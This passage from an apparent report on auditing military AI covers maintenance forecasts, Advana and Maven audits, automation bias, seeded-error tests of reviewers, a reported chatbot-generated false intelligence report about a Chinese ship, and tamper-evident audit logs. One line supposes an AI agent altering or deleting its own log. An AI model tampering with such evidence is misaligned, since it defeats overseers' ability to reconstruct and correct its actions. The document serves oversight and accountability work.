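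An auditor can also work backward from the stock level to the shortage cost it implies. If a depot stocks five pumps against a forecast of four, the implied cost of a shortage is between about $17,000 and $37,000. A commander who thinks an idle transport aircraft costs far more can use this range to argue for a larger stock.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

An auditor needs the original forecasts, with the date and model version of each. Rerunning today's model on old data is a poor substitute, because its training data may include events that happened after the original forecast.

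The auditor should also compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as average demand over the previous four quarters. If the model's forecasts are off by an average of 1.4 pumps a quarter and the baseline's are off by 1.5, the software may not be worth its price. For predictions about individual pumps, the natural baseline is the fixed replacement schedule. If replacing the 100 pumps the model flags catches 30 that were about to fail, and replacing 100 on schedule catches only 12, the model is clearly useful.

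Auditors need to count underestimates and overestimates separately. In the stock example, being one pump short costs nine times as much as having one too many, so a model with a slightly larger average error could be the better choice if it rarely underestimates demand.

Errors can also cancel out across units. Suppose the model forecasts that two squadrons will need four pumps each, but the squadron in a temperate climate uses two and the desert squadron uses six. The total forecast of eight is correct. Yet if each squadron keeps seven pumps, the desert squadron has a 26 percent risk of running short, while the other has pumps it will almost never need. An auditor should therefore measure errors for each unit and equipment type. For parts that fail only once or twice a year, this may require several years of data or grouping similar parts.

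Wood and colleagues point out that retraining a peacetime model for war could itself disrupt operations. An auditor can get some idea of how well a model would perform in wartime without retraining by checking its forecasts from the last large deployment separately from those for ordinary years.

### How past decisions distort the data

When a mechanic replaces a pump early, nobody learns whether it would have failed. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 pumps a 30 percent chance of failing in the next 50 hours, about 70 of them would survive that period without being replaced. A supplier that counts all 100 replacements as prevented failures claims more than three times the real benefit.

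GAO mentions an airline's claim that more than 95 percent of its predictive maintenance prompts are valid. An auditor given such a figure should ask whether someone inspected the removed parts or a mechanic simply agreed with the prompt. Even if the figure is correct, it does not count the parts that failed without a prompt.

Early replacement can also make the next version of the model worse. Suppose pumps run hot before they fail, and mechanics replace every hot pump. New maintenance logs will then show almost no failures among hot pumps, and a model retrained on those logs may give temperature too little weight.

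Engineers can reduce this problem by treating early replacements as "censored" data. For a pump replaced at 600 hours, they record only that it lasted at least that long, without assuming that it failed or would have kept working. The depot that overhauls the old pumps can record how worn each one was. Where a failure would endanger nobody, the force can also leave a random sample of flagged pumps in place and see whether they fail.

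Shortages distort demand data in a similar way. Suppose demand averages six pumps a quarter, but the depot has only four each quarter and records only the pumps it issues. Its records will show an average demand of about 3.8. A forecast of four will look almost perfect, and planners may use it to justify stocking four again.

An auditor can look for the missing demand in requests that the depot could not fill and in parts that mechanics took from other aircraft. Mechanics may have stopped asking for a part they knew was out of stock, so interviews at a few squadrons are useful too.

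### Evidence from the US armed services

GAO's 2022 report contains many examples of apparent success with predictive maintenance. The Army credited it with avoiding $215 million in costs on UH-60 Blackhawk helicopters over six years. The Marine Corps reported that 18 months of predictive maintenance had reduced downtime for amphibious assault vehicles by 32 percent and raised their availability by 6 percent. The Navy said that after it introduced a predictive tool in 2019, pilots of F/A-18s and related jets had about 80 percent fewer episodes of problems such as lack of oxygen.

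Most of these figures are the services' own estimates, and some need more explanation. The Air Force said it had avoided 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance, worth $1.2 million, on eight C-5 cargo aircraft. That is over $14,000 an hour, so the estimate probably includes more than mechanics' time. The pilot episodes had risen from 13 in fiscal 2010 to 165 in fiscal 2017. If the Navy measured the 80 percent fall in episodes from an unusually bad year, part of the fall might have happened anyway.

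Physical evidence is more convincing. Navy and Marine Corps mechanics found contaminated or cracked bearings in H-1 helicopters and replaced them before they failed. The bearings were clearly faulty, though the estimate that replacing them avoided 29 emergency landings is less certain. Sensors on an Army Apache helicopter detected a malfunctioning gearbox that might have failed within hours.

Army officials acknowledged that they had neither a specific measure nor enough past data to show that predictive maintenance had improved readiness. They were confident that it helped, and they may be right. The Army could have tested this by introducing the software in some randomly chosen units before others and comparing the two groups' availability and costs.

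The Navy was the only service with measures designed for predictive maintenance. One goal was to reduce reactive work to 20 percent of F/A-18 maintenance. But a squadron could meet that goal by replacing many healthy parts, since this would increase the share of planned work. An auditor should also check how many parts the squadron used and whether more of its aircraft could fly.

Mechanics also have to act on a forecast for it to be useful. In the Navy's first trial aboard a ship, the crew did not act on the prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. In a second trial on the same ship, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on more of the prompts. Because the Navy made both changes at once, the trial does not show which mattered more. The crew's initial doubts were at least partly justified, so a low response rate does not always mean that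 mechanics are resisting change.

GAO made 16 recommendations. By January 2026, the services had carried out nine, according to GAO's follow-up.

| Service | Name a lead office | Write a plan | Set measures and goals | Monitor and report results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Done | Done | Open | Open |
| Marine Corps | Done | Open | Open | Open |
| Navy | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Air Force | Done | Done | Open | Open |

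Six of the seven open recommendations concern measuring results. The Army expects to develop its measures in 2027. The Air Force had planned to finish its measures by December 2025 but had sent GAO no update by January. The Navy now requires annual reporting and has built a dashboard. GAO's follow-up describes these procedures but gives no new results for readiness or cost, so the public evidence for predictive maintenance still consists largely of the 2022 estimates.

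Even naming a lead office took the Navy more than two years. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2022) recommended in June 2022 that the Navy choose one, and a Navy official agreed, but the Navy did not do so until January 2025.

### The audit of Advana

A faulty data transfer can distort a forecast even if the model works correctly. Advana is a Pentagon platform that collects data on finance, logistics and readiness from 437 other systems. The Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) tested 20 controls on the 387 systems that do not handle finances and found five of them ineffective.

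The Pentagon's AI office, which runs the Advana data platform, had no data-sharing agreements for 78 of the 387 source systems. These agreements set out who checks the data and who corrects errors. The office had checks that data from financial systems arrived complete and in the right format, but it had no such checks across the whole platform. When a transfer failed, Advana did not automatically notify the source system's owner.

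The inspector general also examined the access forms of 29 users who could change how data moved into Advana and found that 26 forms did not properly support the access. Fourteen contractors' forms had expired, one of them in May 2019.

Suppose a depot changes the format of its part numbers, and Advana rejects a third of its pump orders as a result. Recorded demand would fall from six pumps a quarter to four, and the next forecast would probably fall too. The depot's staff would not know anything was wrong unless someone told them. Comparing the number of records sent with the number received would reveal the problem at once, whereas an auditor tracing the data's lineage might find it only after the depot ran out of pumps.

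The audit found missing controls, but the auditors did not check the accuracy of the source data or Advana's outputs, so the audit did not show that Advana's data were wrong. In the three systems the auditors examined closely, users had built their own checks. Staff could give only limited examples of senior leaders routinely using Advana's non-financial data, but the auditors noted that decisions about munitions and the time needed to refill stocks affect the whole department.

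The AI office rejected four of the audit's 12 recommendations and agreed to seven, but the inspector general found its plans adequate for only two of those seven. The public version omits the reply to the twelfth. The inspector general therefore lists ten as unresolved. MeriTalk reported that the office did not agree with ten recommendations, but the ten unresolved ones include five that it agreed to.

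Officials first told the auditors that they did not think the federal security standard applied to all of Advana's source systems, and that staff shortages and turnover had contributed to the problems. The inspector general replied that the department's instruction requires the standard without exceptions. If some controls cost too much, the office could document that it accepts the risk.

The office argued in its formal response that Advana provides tools for using data and does not supply a finished, checked dataset. It said each connection needs different checks, which the people who build it should design with the source system's experts. It also planned to reduce the number of data-sharing agreements so authorized users could get data more easily.

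The office is partly right, since it cannot know the normal pressure range of every pump as a maintenance expert can. But it could still check for missing records, which requires no knowledge of pumps. Its argument is weakest against the recommendation to display a warning that data may be inaccurate or incomplete. The office rejected the warning even though it acknowledged that every major source system contains such data, which a planner looking at a neat chart of pump demand may not know.

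The auditors finished their work in November 2025, and the platform has since changed. *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability*, a Department of War memo from January 2026, divided Advana into three programs, including a War Data Platform for warfighting and intelligence. The department later announced that an independent examination had given this platform a clean opinion for the period up to June 30, 2026. That opinion concerns controls over financial reporting, so it does not address the inspector general's findings about logistics data.

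### When Maven handles both supplies and targets

The AI office is also extending Maven to logistics. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had replaced six to ten other data systems, according to Defense One. He wants to connect data from the sensor to the final decision. Defence Blog's *Gallatin AI wins US Army contract for contested logistics software* reports that a planning program called Navigator already runs inside Maven and uses Army data on inventory, personnel and equipment.

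Combining these uses has advantages. Before a commander approves a proposed operation, a planner could see that it would use up a month's supply of a missile. An auditor could compare forecasts of munitions use with the strikes that took place, without matching records from separate systems.

A supply error could also affect targeting. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how users can compare aircraft and other weapons for a strike by distance, time and fuel. If Maven also ranked them by available munitions, an outdated inventory could lead it to recommend a less suitable weapon. A supply error that once took months to ground an aircraft could then influence a strike within minutes. Auditors would need to hold any supply data used in targeting to the stricter testing and record-keeping standards expected of targeting software.

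Auditors may also find it harder to get access to records. They may need higher clearances to see maintenance records if the only complete copy is on a classified targeting platform. The defense secretary could also more easily argue that an inspector general's logistics audit requires access to operational plans, which would allow him to stop it. And the department might claim that the White House's rules for civilian AI no longer apply to a supply tool once it is part of a national security system.

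The department could avoid much of this by keeping a separate copy of the supply forecasts, stock levels and maintenance outcomes on a less classified network. The contract should give auditors access to that copy and require the supplier to report changes to the forecasting model separately from changes to the targeting software.

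## Checking whether human review works

Most rules for military AI rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. A list of names and times can show that an officer approved every alert, but not whether anyone looked at the images. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that involve AI, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. An auditor therefore has to test the reviewers as well as the software.

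### How reviewers fail

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, can lead an analyst to approve a fuel truck that the software mislabelled as a launcher, or to overlook a real launcher because the software raised no alert.

The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's output despite good evidence that it is reliable. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

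Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe. Human errors also contributed, and established practice favored the automated settings. Crews who follow that practice may trust the machine too much without being careless, so an auditor should read a unit's standing orders before blaming its operators.

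People also misidentify aircraft when they aren't using AI. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. Navy investigators blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment, according to Military Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The battle watch captain did not order a halt until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. To find out whether software makes reviewers worse, an auditor needs to compare them with people doing the same job without it.

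Better software can make automation bias more common. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 300 correct alerts in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. But if ten out of eleven alerts are false, as in the border example, analysts may start to dismiss the real ones too.

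### Workload, rank and deadlines

Suppose two analysts receive 120 alerts in an eight-hour shift. If they take no breaks and the alerts arrive evenly, they have 960 minutes between them, or 8 minutes per alert. If 60 of the alerts arrive in a single hour, they have 2 minutes for each of those.

If two analysts receive 120 alerts in an eight-hour shift and a proper check takes 20 minutes, they can properly check only 48 of them, even if the log contains 120 approvals. An auditor can calculate the shortfall of 72 from the staff schedule and the alert log without viewing any images.

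More staff would help, but they may be hard to find. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's former head, said targeting had become a moribund career field over two decades of counterterrorism. He said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs, according to The Decoder.

Rank can also affect a review. A sergeant may hesitate to reject an alert that a colonel has already mentioned in a briefing. As a precaution, the most junior reviewer can record a judgment before anyone senior comments. An auditor can measure the effect by giving two groups of analysts the same wrong alert, with a note of a senior officer's approval attached for only one group.

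Deadlines matter most when the unit sets them itself. An incoming missile leaves no time for a long check, but a planner who wants 200 targets by Friday could accept 150. The auditor should ask who set the deadline and what would have happened if the unit had missed it.

### What an auditor should measure

The audit log should record when each reviewer opened a case, what they looked at and when they decided. If most approvals came within 10 seconds and the satellite image takes 15 seconds to load, the reviewers cannot have examined the image in those cases. Long times are weaker evidence of careful review, because an analyst may leave a case open while working on something else. A quick rejection may be reasonable if the error is obvious.

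Reviewers also need evidence that does not depend on the software's output. Two intelligence reports are not independent if both copied the same entry in a target database. At Minab, a reviewer who consulted only the target record would have seen the same outdated information as the software. Tracing each source to its origin will reveal whether they share one.

The rate at which reviewers overrule the software becomes useful when combined with test results. Suppose field tests show that half of a detector's alerts are false, but analysts accept 95 percent of them. Even if every alert they rejected was false, they still accepted 90 percent of the false ones. No single overrule rate is correct for every system, because reviewers of a very accurate detector should rarely need to reject anything.

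The most direct way to measure whether reviewers catch errors is a seeded-error test, in which the auditor mixes outputs known to be wrong into their work. Suppose a unit reviews 500 outputs. The auditor has altered 50 of them to be wrong, and the other 450 come from old cases in which later evidence confirmed the output.

| | Accepted | Overruled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 30 | 20 | 50 |
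| Right outputs | 405 | 45 | 450 |
| Total | 435 | 65 | 500 |

The reviewers approved 60 percent of the software's errors, and 45 of their 65 rejections were of correct outputs. A ministry might still present their 87 percent rate of agreement with the software as a sign of healthy teamwork, and the rejections as proof of independent thinking.

The software was right in 90 percent of these cases before the review. If reviewers corrected every wrong output they rejected, the final decisions were right in only 85 percent. The review may still have been worthwhile, because preventing an attack on a clinic can matter much more than wrongly dismissing an alert that another analyst will see an hour later. But the unit should know about both kinds of mistake, and it can't learn about either from the agreement rate.

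With only 50 seeded errors, the true share that passes review could plausibly be from about 46 to 72 percent. The auditor would need more cases to compare night shifts with day shifts, or one kind of error with another.

The seeded errors should resemble the unit's real ones, such as an old image with a new date or a protected site missing from a list. Reviewers should also be able to detect them with the material they have. Otherwise, a missed error shows that reviewers lack evidence, not that they are inattentive. To test for overlooked threats, the auditor can remove a correct alert and see whether anyone notices the object without it.

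This test is safest on a separate copy of the system. However, reviewers who know they are being tested may be unusually careful, so the result is probably better than their everyday performance. Airport security services avoid this problem by inserting pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags during normal shifts. A military unit could do something similar only if someone outside the shift kept the list of false outputs and could stop each one before a commander acted on it.

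### Experiments with aircraft identification

In a 2024 journal article, Horowitz and Kahn reported one of the largest experiments on automation bias in a military setting. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they saw ten aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds each, with some features partly or fully hidden.

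In most rounds, participants answered and then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23 percent of the time.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after its advice, with a 25 percent chance, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Participants who did badly in the practice rounds were also more likely to switch. Switching after AI advice rose by about 3.5 percentage points in harder rounds, but these rounds had both shorter time limits and better-hidden features, so the time limit may not have been the cause.

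Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. To address the second problem, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

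In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When its advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill in the practice rounds.

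The difference is fairly large and suggests that future officers are not especially gullible about AI. It is less clear that training caused the difference, because people were not randomly assigned to West Point and the two surveys took place three years apart. Background in AI did not significantly predict these errors, so AI education is a less convincing explanation than something else about the cadets or the academy. The cadets were also taking a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit, which is very different from reviewing AI output in the seventh hour of a shift.

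Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials, and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures are probably too high. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer, and they report 516 such trials for cadets. But 236 cadets, each with five easier rounds and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce only about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind. The 516 therefore seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who had no reason to change the answer.

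Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent of the time when told that testing was still under way. The researchers treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which is reasonable if such labels are true. In the experiment, however, the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. If a supplier exaggerates how well its software has been tested, careful officers could therefore become less careful about checking the software's advice.

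Studies of language models suggest something similar, although they did not use military participants. In January 2026, researchers at Wharton found that people using these models spent less and less time scrutinizing the results and relied on them even when they knew the results were wrong, according to Defense One (2026). The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". Explanations may not help, since in some experiments they made people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

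### The false report about a Chinese ship

A case reported in September 2026 suggests what can happen when people trust a language model's text. CNN reported that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. According to CNN's sources, the claim was false and came from an AI chatbot.

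An analyst at a special operations command had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which the analyst then distributed, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

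All of this comes from unnamed people. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four of CNN's sources said the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One said the report "almost started a war".

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's requests for comment, and the Pentagon had not responded to Engadget by the time it published *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. Accounts differ on the command's role. Gulf News quotes a letter from the senators who asked inspectors general to investigate, which says that Special Operations Command Pacific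 had distributed the report. Most accounts of CNN's story say only that the information about the manifest came from the command.

If CNN's account is right, human review stopped the operation when officials looked more closely at the report shortly before the operation was due to begin. One late success doesn't show that the process was reliable. One of CNN's sources said this was not the only such error since these tools had spread through the government. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials also said there was no single standard for checking information produced by AI.

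Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian version of the story, reports that several sources said young analysts in particular were likely to trust these tools without enough questioning, and that some older officials complained of pressure to publish faster. The report's standard format may have made matters worse, because officers are used to trusting documents in that format.

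Checking the cited sources would probably have caught the error before the analyst sent the report on. The analyst, or preferably someone else, would start with the sentence that would justify boarding the ship, identify the document cited for it, and read that document in its original system rather than the chatbot's summary. If the report cites the manifest as listing centrifuge parts but the manifest lists "industrial pumps", a specialist should review the report before it goes any further.

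An accurate quotation would not prove what was in the hold, because a manifest can be false and some industrial parts have both civilian and nuclear uses. The reviewer would also need to confirm that the intercepted messages referred to the same ship. But if no source mentioned nuclear components, a person could have found that out in minutes without knowing how the chatbot worked.

### Comparing the remedies

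A second, independent review would catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs. In the seeded-error example, one review let 30 of the 50 errors pass. If a second reviewer worked independently with the same error rates, and either reviewer could reject an output, 18 errors would pass, but the number of correct outputs rejected would rise from 45 to about 86 of the 450. Reviewing everything twice would also leave the two analysts with 120 alerts only 4 minutes for each review. A second reviewer who can see the first one's approval may simply agree with it, so the unit should hide that decision until both have finished.

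Mandatory source checks are the best remedy for written reports because they directly address invented or misread evidence. But at 5 minutes each, checks on 120 alerts would take 10 of the two analysts' 16 hours. They also cannot correct a source that is out of date.

A pacing limit caps how many cases a person may review in an hour. At 15 minutes per alert, the two analysts could handle 64 of their 120 alerts, and the unit would have to decide what to do with the other 56. It could add staff, postpone the less urgent alerts or raise the detector's threshold, though the detector would then miss more threats. The limit at least forces the unit to make that choice openly. Locking the "approve" button for 15 minutes would do little by itself, because an analyst can wait without checking anything.

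Training adds less time to an operation, but the evidence for it is mixed. The West Point results are encouraging, though they don't show which part of the cadets' education helped, if any did. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that people who know a little about AI may rely on it more, so a one-hour introduction could be worse than none. Practice on seeded errors, with feedback, seems more promising because it teaches analysts how their own system fails. The unit can repeat the test a few months later to see whether the training worked.

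Another approach is to withhold the machine's answer until the analyst has given one. If the software flags a vehicle, it can show the image without the label or score, and the analyst might record "fuel truck" before seeing that the software labelled it "launcher". If the two disagree, the case goes to someone else. This also gives the auditor a record of each time the software changed a person's mind. In both aircraft experiments, participants answered before seeing the advice, but neither experiment compared this with showing the advice first, so we can't tell from them how many errors the method prevents.

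Withholding the software's answer from reviewers works only partly when the software also selects what they see. In the border example, nobody can review all 10,000 tracks before learning which ones the detector flagged, and an analyst who receives only flagged tracks already knows the detector's answer. Mixing in some unflagged tracks would help, but it would add work.

Kahn and colleagues cite research favoring designs that make people think critically about an output and verify it independently. For a decision that could kill people, the strongest combination is probably to withhold the AI's answer, require a check of the sources, and have a second person review the case without seeing the first decision. Few units could do this for every alert.

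### When delay costs lives

Officers have a serious objection to all of these checks, which is that a launcher about to fire may kill people while an analyst looks for a second source. Rejecting a correct warning can be as deadly as accepting a false one. Supporters of rapid adoption also argue that the United States must not fall behind an adversary such as China that might decide faster.

But the objection applies only when time is short. A missile in flight leaves seconds to respond, while a fixed building will usually still be there tomorrow, and a cargo ship takes days to cross a sea. In a fast campaign, planners create part of the time pressure themselves through the number of targets they choose. The amount of checking can therefore depend on how much harm a mistake could do and how long the unit can wait.

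| Decision | Time usually available | Reasonable minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting an incoming missile | Seconds | Limits that commanders set and test in advance, with a review of every firing afterward |
| Attacking a mobile launcher in open country | Minutes | One trained analyst checks a current image and the list of protected sites |
| Attacking a fixed building | Hours or days | The analyst answers before seeing the label, then a second person checks the sources independently |
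| Boarding another country's ship | Hours or days | The same, plus a specialist on the alleged cargo and confirmation that a person has read the original documents |
| Replacing a pump early | Days | A mechanic's inspection, with occasional seeded errors |

Commanders should write down these categories before an operation, because a unit under pressure may otherwise treat every case as urgent. An auditor can sample cases that skipped the longer check and ask what would have happened if the unit had waited another hour. If many of them involved buildings that had stood in the same place for years, the urgent category is too broad.

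The armed forces should also measure the harm caused by delay. For each longer check, they can log whether the launcher moved, whether it fired and whether the check changed the decision. If a 20-minute check lets five launchers escape for every wrong attack it prevents, commanders may have good reason to shorten it for that kind of target. Without these figures, commanders and their overseers cannot tell whether the check is too slow or merely inconvenient for the unit.

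## Reconstructing a decision and assigning responsibility

After a bad decision, investigators have to establish what the software produced, what people saw and how they responded before anyone can fairly decide who is responsible. Both tasks depend on the audit log, a time-stamped record of inputs, outputs, software versions and human actions.

Suppose a navy is at war with an enemy that attacks harbors with explosive drone boats. One night, detection software at a coastal command post flags a small boat eight nautical miles out as a drone boat. It is heading for the harbor at 24 knots, so it will arrive in 20 minutes. An operator confirms the alert, and the commander orders a patrol boat to intercept. When nobody answers the radio, the patrol boat opens fire. The target turns out to be a fishing boat, and two of its crew die.

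### What the log must hold

A complete log of this alert would contain eight kinds of record.

| Record | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Copy of the inputs | The radar track and a thermal image with two warm shapes on the deck |
| Model version | 3.2, installed two days earlier |
| Threshold | 0.80, which the commander had lowered from 0.90 three weeks earlier |
| Output and confidence | "Drone boat", 0.86, at 02:14:00 |
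| What the screen showed | Operator: the label, score and radar track, with the image panel reading "loading" until 02:15:30. Commander: a summary with no image |
| Who saw it and when | The operator at 02:14:20 and the commander at 02:16:10 |
| What they did | The operator confirmed the alert at 02:14:55, and the commander ordered the interception at 02:17:00 |
| Their stated reason | Operator: "Fast, heading for harbor, no identification signal." Commander: "Operator confirmed." |

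A copy of the software's inputs doesn't show what the operator knew, because the software may hold an image that it never displayed. A record of what appeared on the screen is therefore needed too, though it is easy to overlook. The unit can record the screen or list each item with the time it appeared.

*Epistemic Delegation*, an article in Small Wars Journal (2026), recommends that forces also specify who may challenge or override an output, and record any disagreement with it. In the example, a note that a second operator had doubted the label would matter a great deal.

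If an AI agent can run commands and edit files, its log must go to a system that the agent cannot change, because a malfunctioning agent could otherwise alter or delete the evidence.

### Detecting changes to the log

People can also tamper with a log, especially if they fear blame. A hash chain makes this easier to detect. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, such as the 64 characters that the widely used SHA-256 function produces. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, while changing a single letter gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each record carries the fingerprint of the one before:

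fingerprint of record *n* = H(contents of record *n*, fingerprint of record *n* − 1)

Here H is the hash function. Suppose the operator's confirmation is record 212, and somebody later changes its time from 02:14:55 to 02:15:55 so that she appears to have waited for the image. Record 212 now has a new fingerprint, which doesn't match the one stored in record 213.

Someone who controls the whole log could hide the change by recalculating every later fingerprint, which might take only seconds. To prevent this, the unit can send its latest fingerprint every hour to an outside body, such as an inspector general. The recalculated chain would then conflict with the fingerprints the inspector general already holds. A fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the records, so the unit can share it without sharing classified material.

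A hash chain can show that a log was altered, but not that it was complete or true to begin with. The chain stays intact even if the software never recorded an alert or the operator typed "checked thermal image" without looking at it. Investigators can look for omissions by comparing the log with records from other systems, such as radio recordings or the radar's own list of tracks.

### Replaying the software

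In a replay, investigators run the saved inputs through the same model version with the same settings. If the fishing boat scores 0.86 again, they have probably restored the right version and inputs. They can then change one thing at a time.

Suppose the previous version, 3.1, gives the same boat a score of 0.71. That version would not have raised an alert at either threshold, and version 3.2 would not have raised one at 0.90. The false alert therefore required both the supplier's update and the commander's lower threshold.

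A replay isn't possible if the supplier has changed the model and nobody kept the old version, so contracts should require someone to keep it. Running the current version shows only how today's software would treat the boat.

Some language models choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Investigators can run the model many times to see how often an error recurs. If the same nonexistent cargo appears in 31 of 200 runs, the true rate is probably between about 11 and 21 percent. Investigators still need the saved text to establish what the analyst read. Recording the starting value of the random-number generator makes it easier to reproduce an answer, but small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can still change it.

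Replay also fails if the unit did not keep the inputs. Storing every hour of video is expensive, so a unit may keep only the minute around each alert. If the software then missed a real drone boat, the unit would have nothing to replay unless it had also kept some footage without alerts. Databases change, so investigators also need the copy of the record that the software used on the day, as with the Minab strike.

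### What investigators can establish

The table compares what investigators could learn from the full log with what they could learn if one record were missing.

| Question | Full log | No model version | No screen record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the supplier's update contribute to the alert? | Yes, because version 3.1 gives a score of 0.71 | Unknown | Yes |
| Had an official approved this version? | No, the approval covers only version 3.1 | Unknown | No |
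| Could the operator have seen the people on board before she confirmed the alert? | No, the image loaded 35 seconds later | No | Unknown |
| Did the commander have time to wait for the image? | Yes, the boat was still 17 minutes away | Yes | Yes |

If the model version was not recorded, the supplier could report that its current software scores the boat at only 0.40 and that the fault no longer exists. Investigators could not tell whether the fault came with the update or was already there during the original tests. If the supplier has kept every old version, investigators could run each one and look for a score of 0.86, but more than one version might produce it.

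The lack of a screen record would probably hurt the operator most. The log would contain an image of two people on deck and show that she confirmed the alert 35 seconds after opening it, so she would appear to have ignored the image. Her account might be true, but she would have no record to support it.

Even the full log covers only the command post. To find out whether the patrol boat's crew could see the fishermen before firing, investigators would need the crew's testimony, camera footage and radio recordings.

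### Who answers for the decision

Several people and institutions may share responsibility for the deaths, but each has to meet a different test.

| Who | Test | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Did its forces break an international obligation? | The orders, the unit involved and the checks that were feasible |
| The commander | Was the order reasonable on the information available? Did the commander know, or should they have known, of subordinates' crimes and fail to act? | The commander's screen, standing orders and reports of earlier errors |
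| The operator | Did the operator carry out their duties with reasonable care? | The operator's screen, training, workload and orders |
| The official who approved fielding | Did the evidence support this use, and did the official follow the binding rules? | The approval, test report, legal review and any waivers |
| The supplier | Did the product meet the contract, and did the supplier disclose known dangers? | Specifications, update notices, warnings and test results |
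| The minister | Did the minister give the legislature a truthful account and act on what the department knew? | Dated briefings, public statements and corrections |

A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and it can't avoid that responsibility by blaming software. Killing civilians by mistake does not always break the law of war, but the law does require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. In the example, waiting another minute for the image was clearly feasible.

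Under command responsibility, a commander may be liable for failing to act after learning of a subordinate's crime or receiving information that should have made it clear. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, require commanders to prevent and punish such crimes. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a form of command responsibility. A false alert does not trigger this rule by itself, because software can't commit a crime.

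The commander's order has to be judged on what was known at the time. Sullivan's article for the Lieber Institute quotes a US Navy handbook that calls for an "honest determination" of whether a civilian is taking part in fighting, based on "all relevant available facts". An honest mistake will usually rule out the intent that most war crimes require, though a careless commander may still face military discipline.

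Suppose the unit's files contain two recent false alerts about fishing boats, and the commander has a standing order requiring operators to confirm every alert within a minute. The commander then had good reason to expect another error, and his own order created the time pressure.

A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes a harder case in which a commander has 90 seconds to decide on a strike that an ally's AI has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The article reports finding no published Australian doctrine on the standard a commander must meet when acting on such a recommendation, although the ordinary test of a reasonable commander still applies. The commander has to ask a legal officer whether the ally's rules or Australia's apply.

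As one remedy, the author proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, its confidence, the model's identifier and any warning about its data. The commander would acknowledge each item before authorizing the strike. The unit would also keep a review record that identifies the model and describes what people did to verify the target. The author suggests that units try these steps but gives no trial results. In the harbor example, reading out "version 3.2, updated two days ago" might have prompted the commander to ask whether anyone had tested that version.

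The operator has a good defense if she followed the standing order and had no image. Under US military law, for example, she could be guilty of dereliction of duty if she knew or should have known her duties and neglected them. If she had been trained never to confirm an alert without an image, investigators would have to ask why the commander ordered otherwise.

The official who approved version 3.1 may have acted properly, since the tests covered that version. Investigators would need to find out who allowed the supplier to install 3.2. If the approval let the supplier make updates without new tests, the official is partly responsible for that choice.

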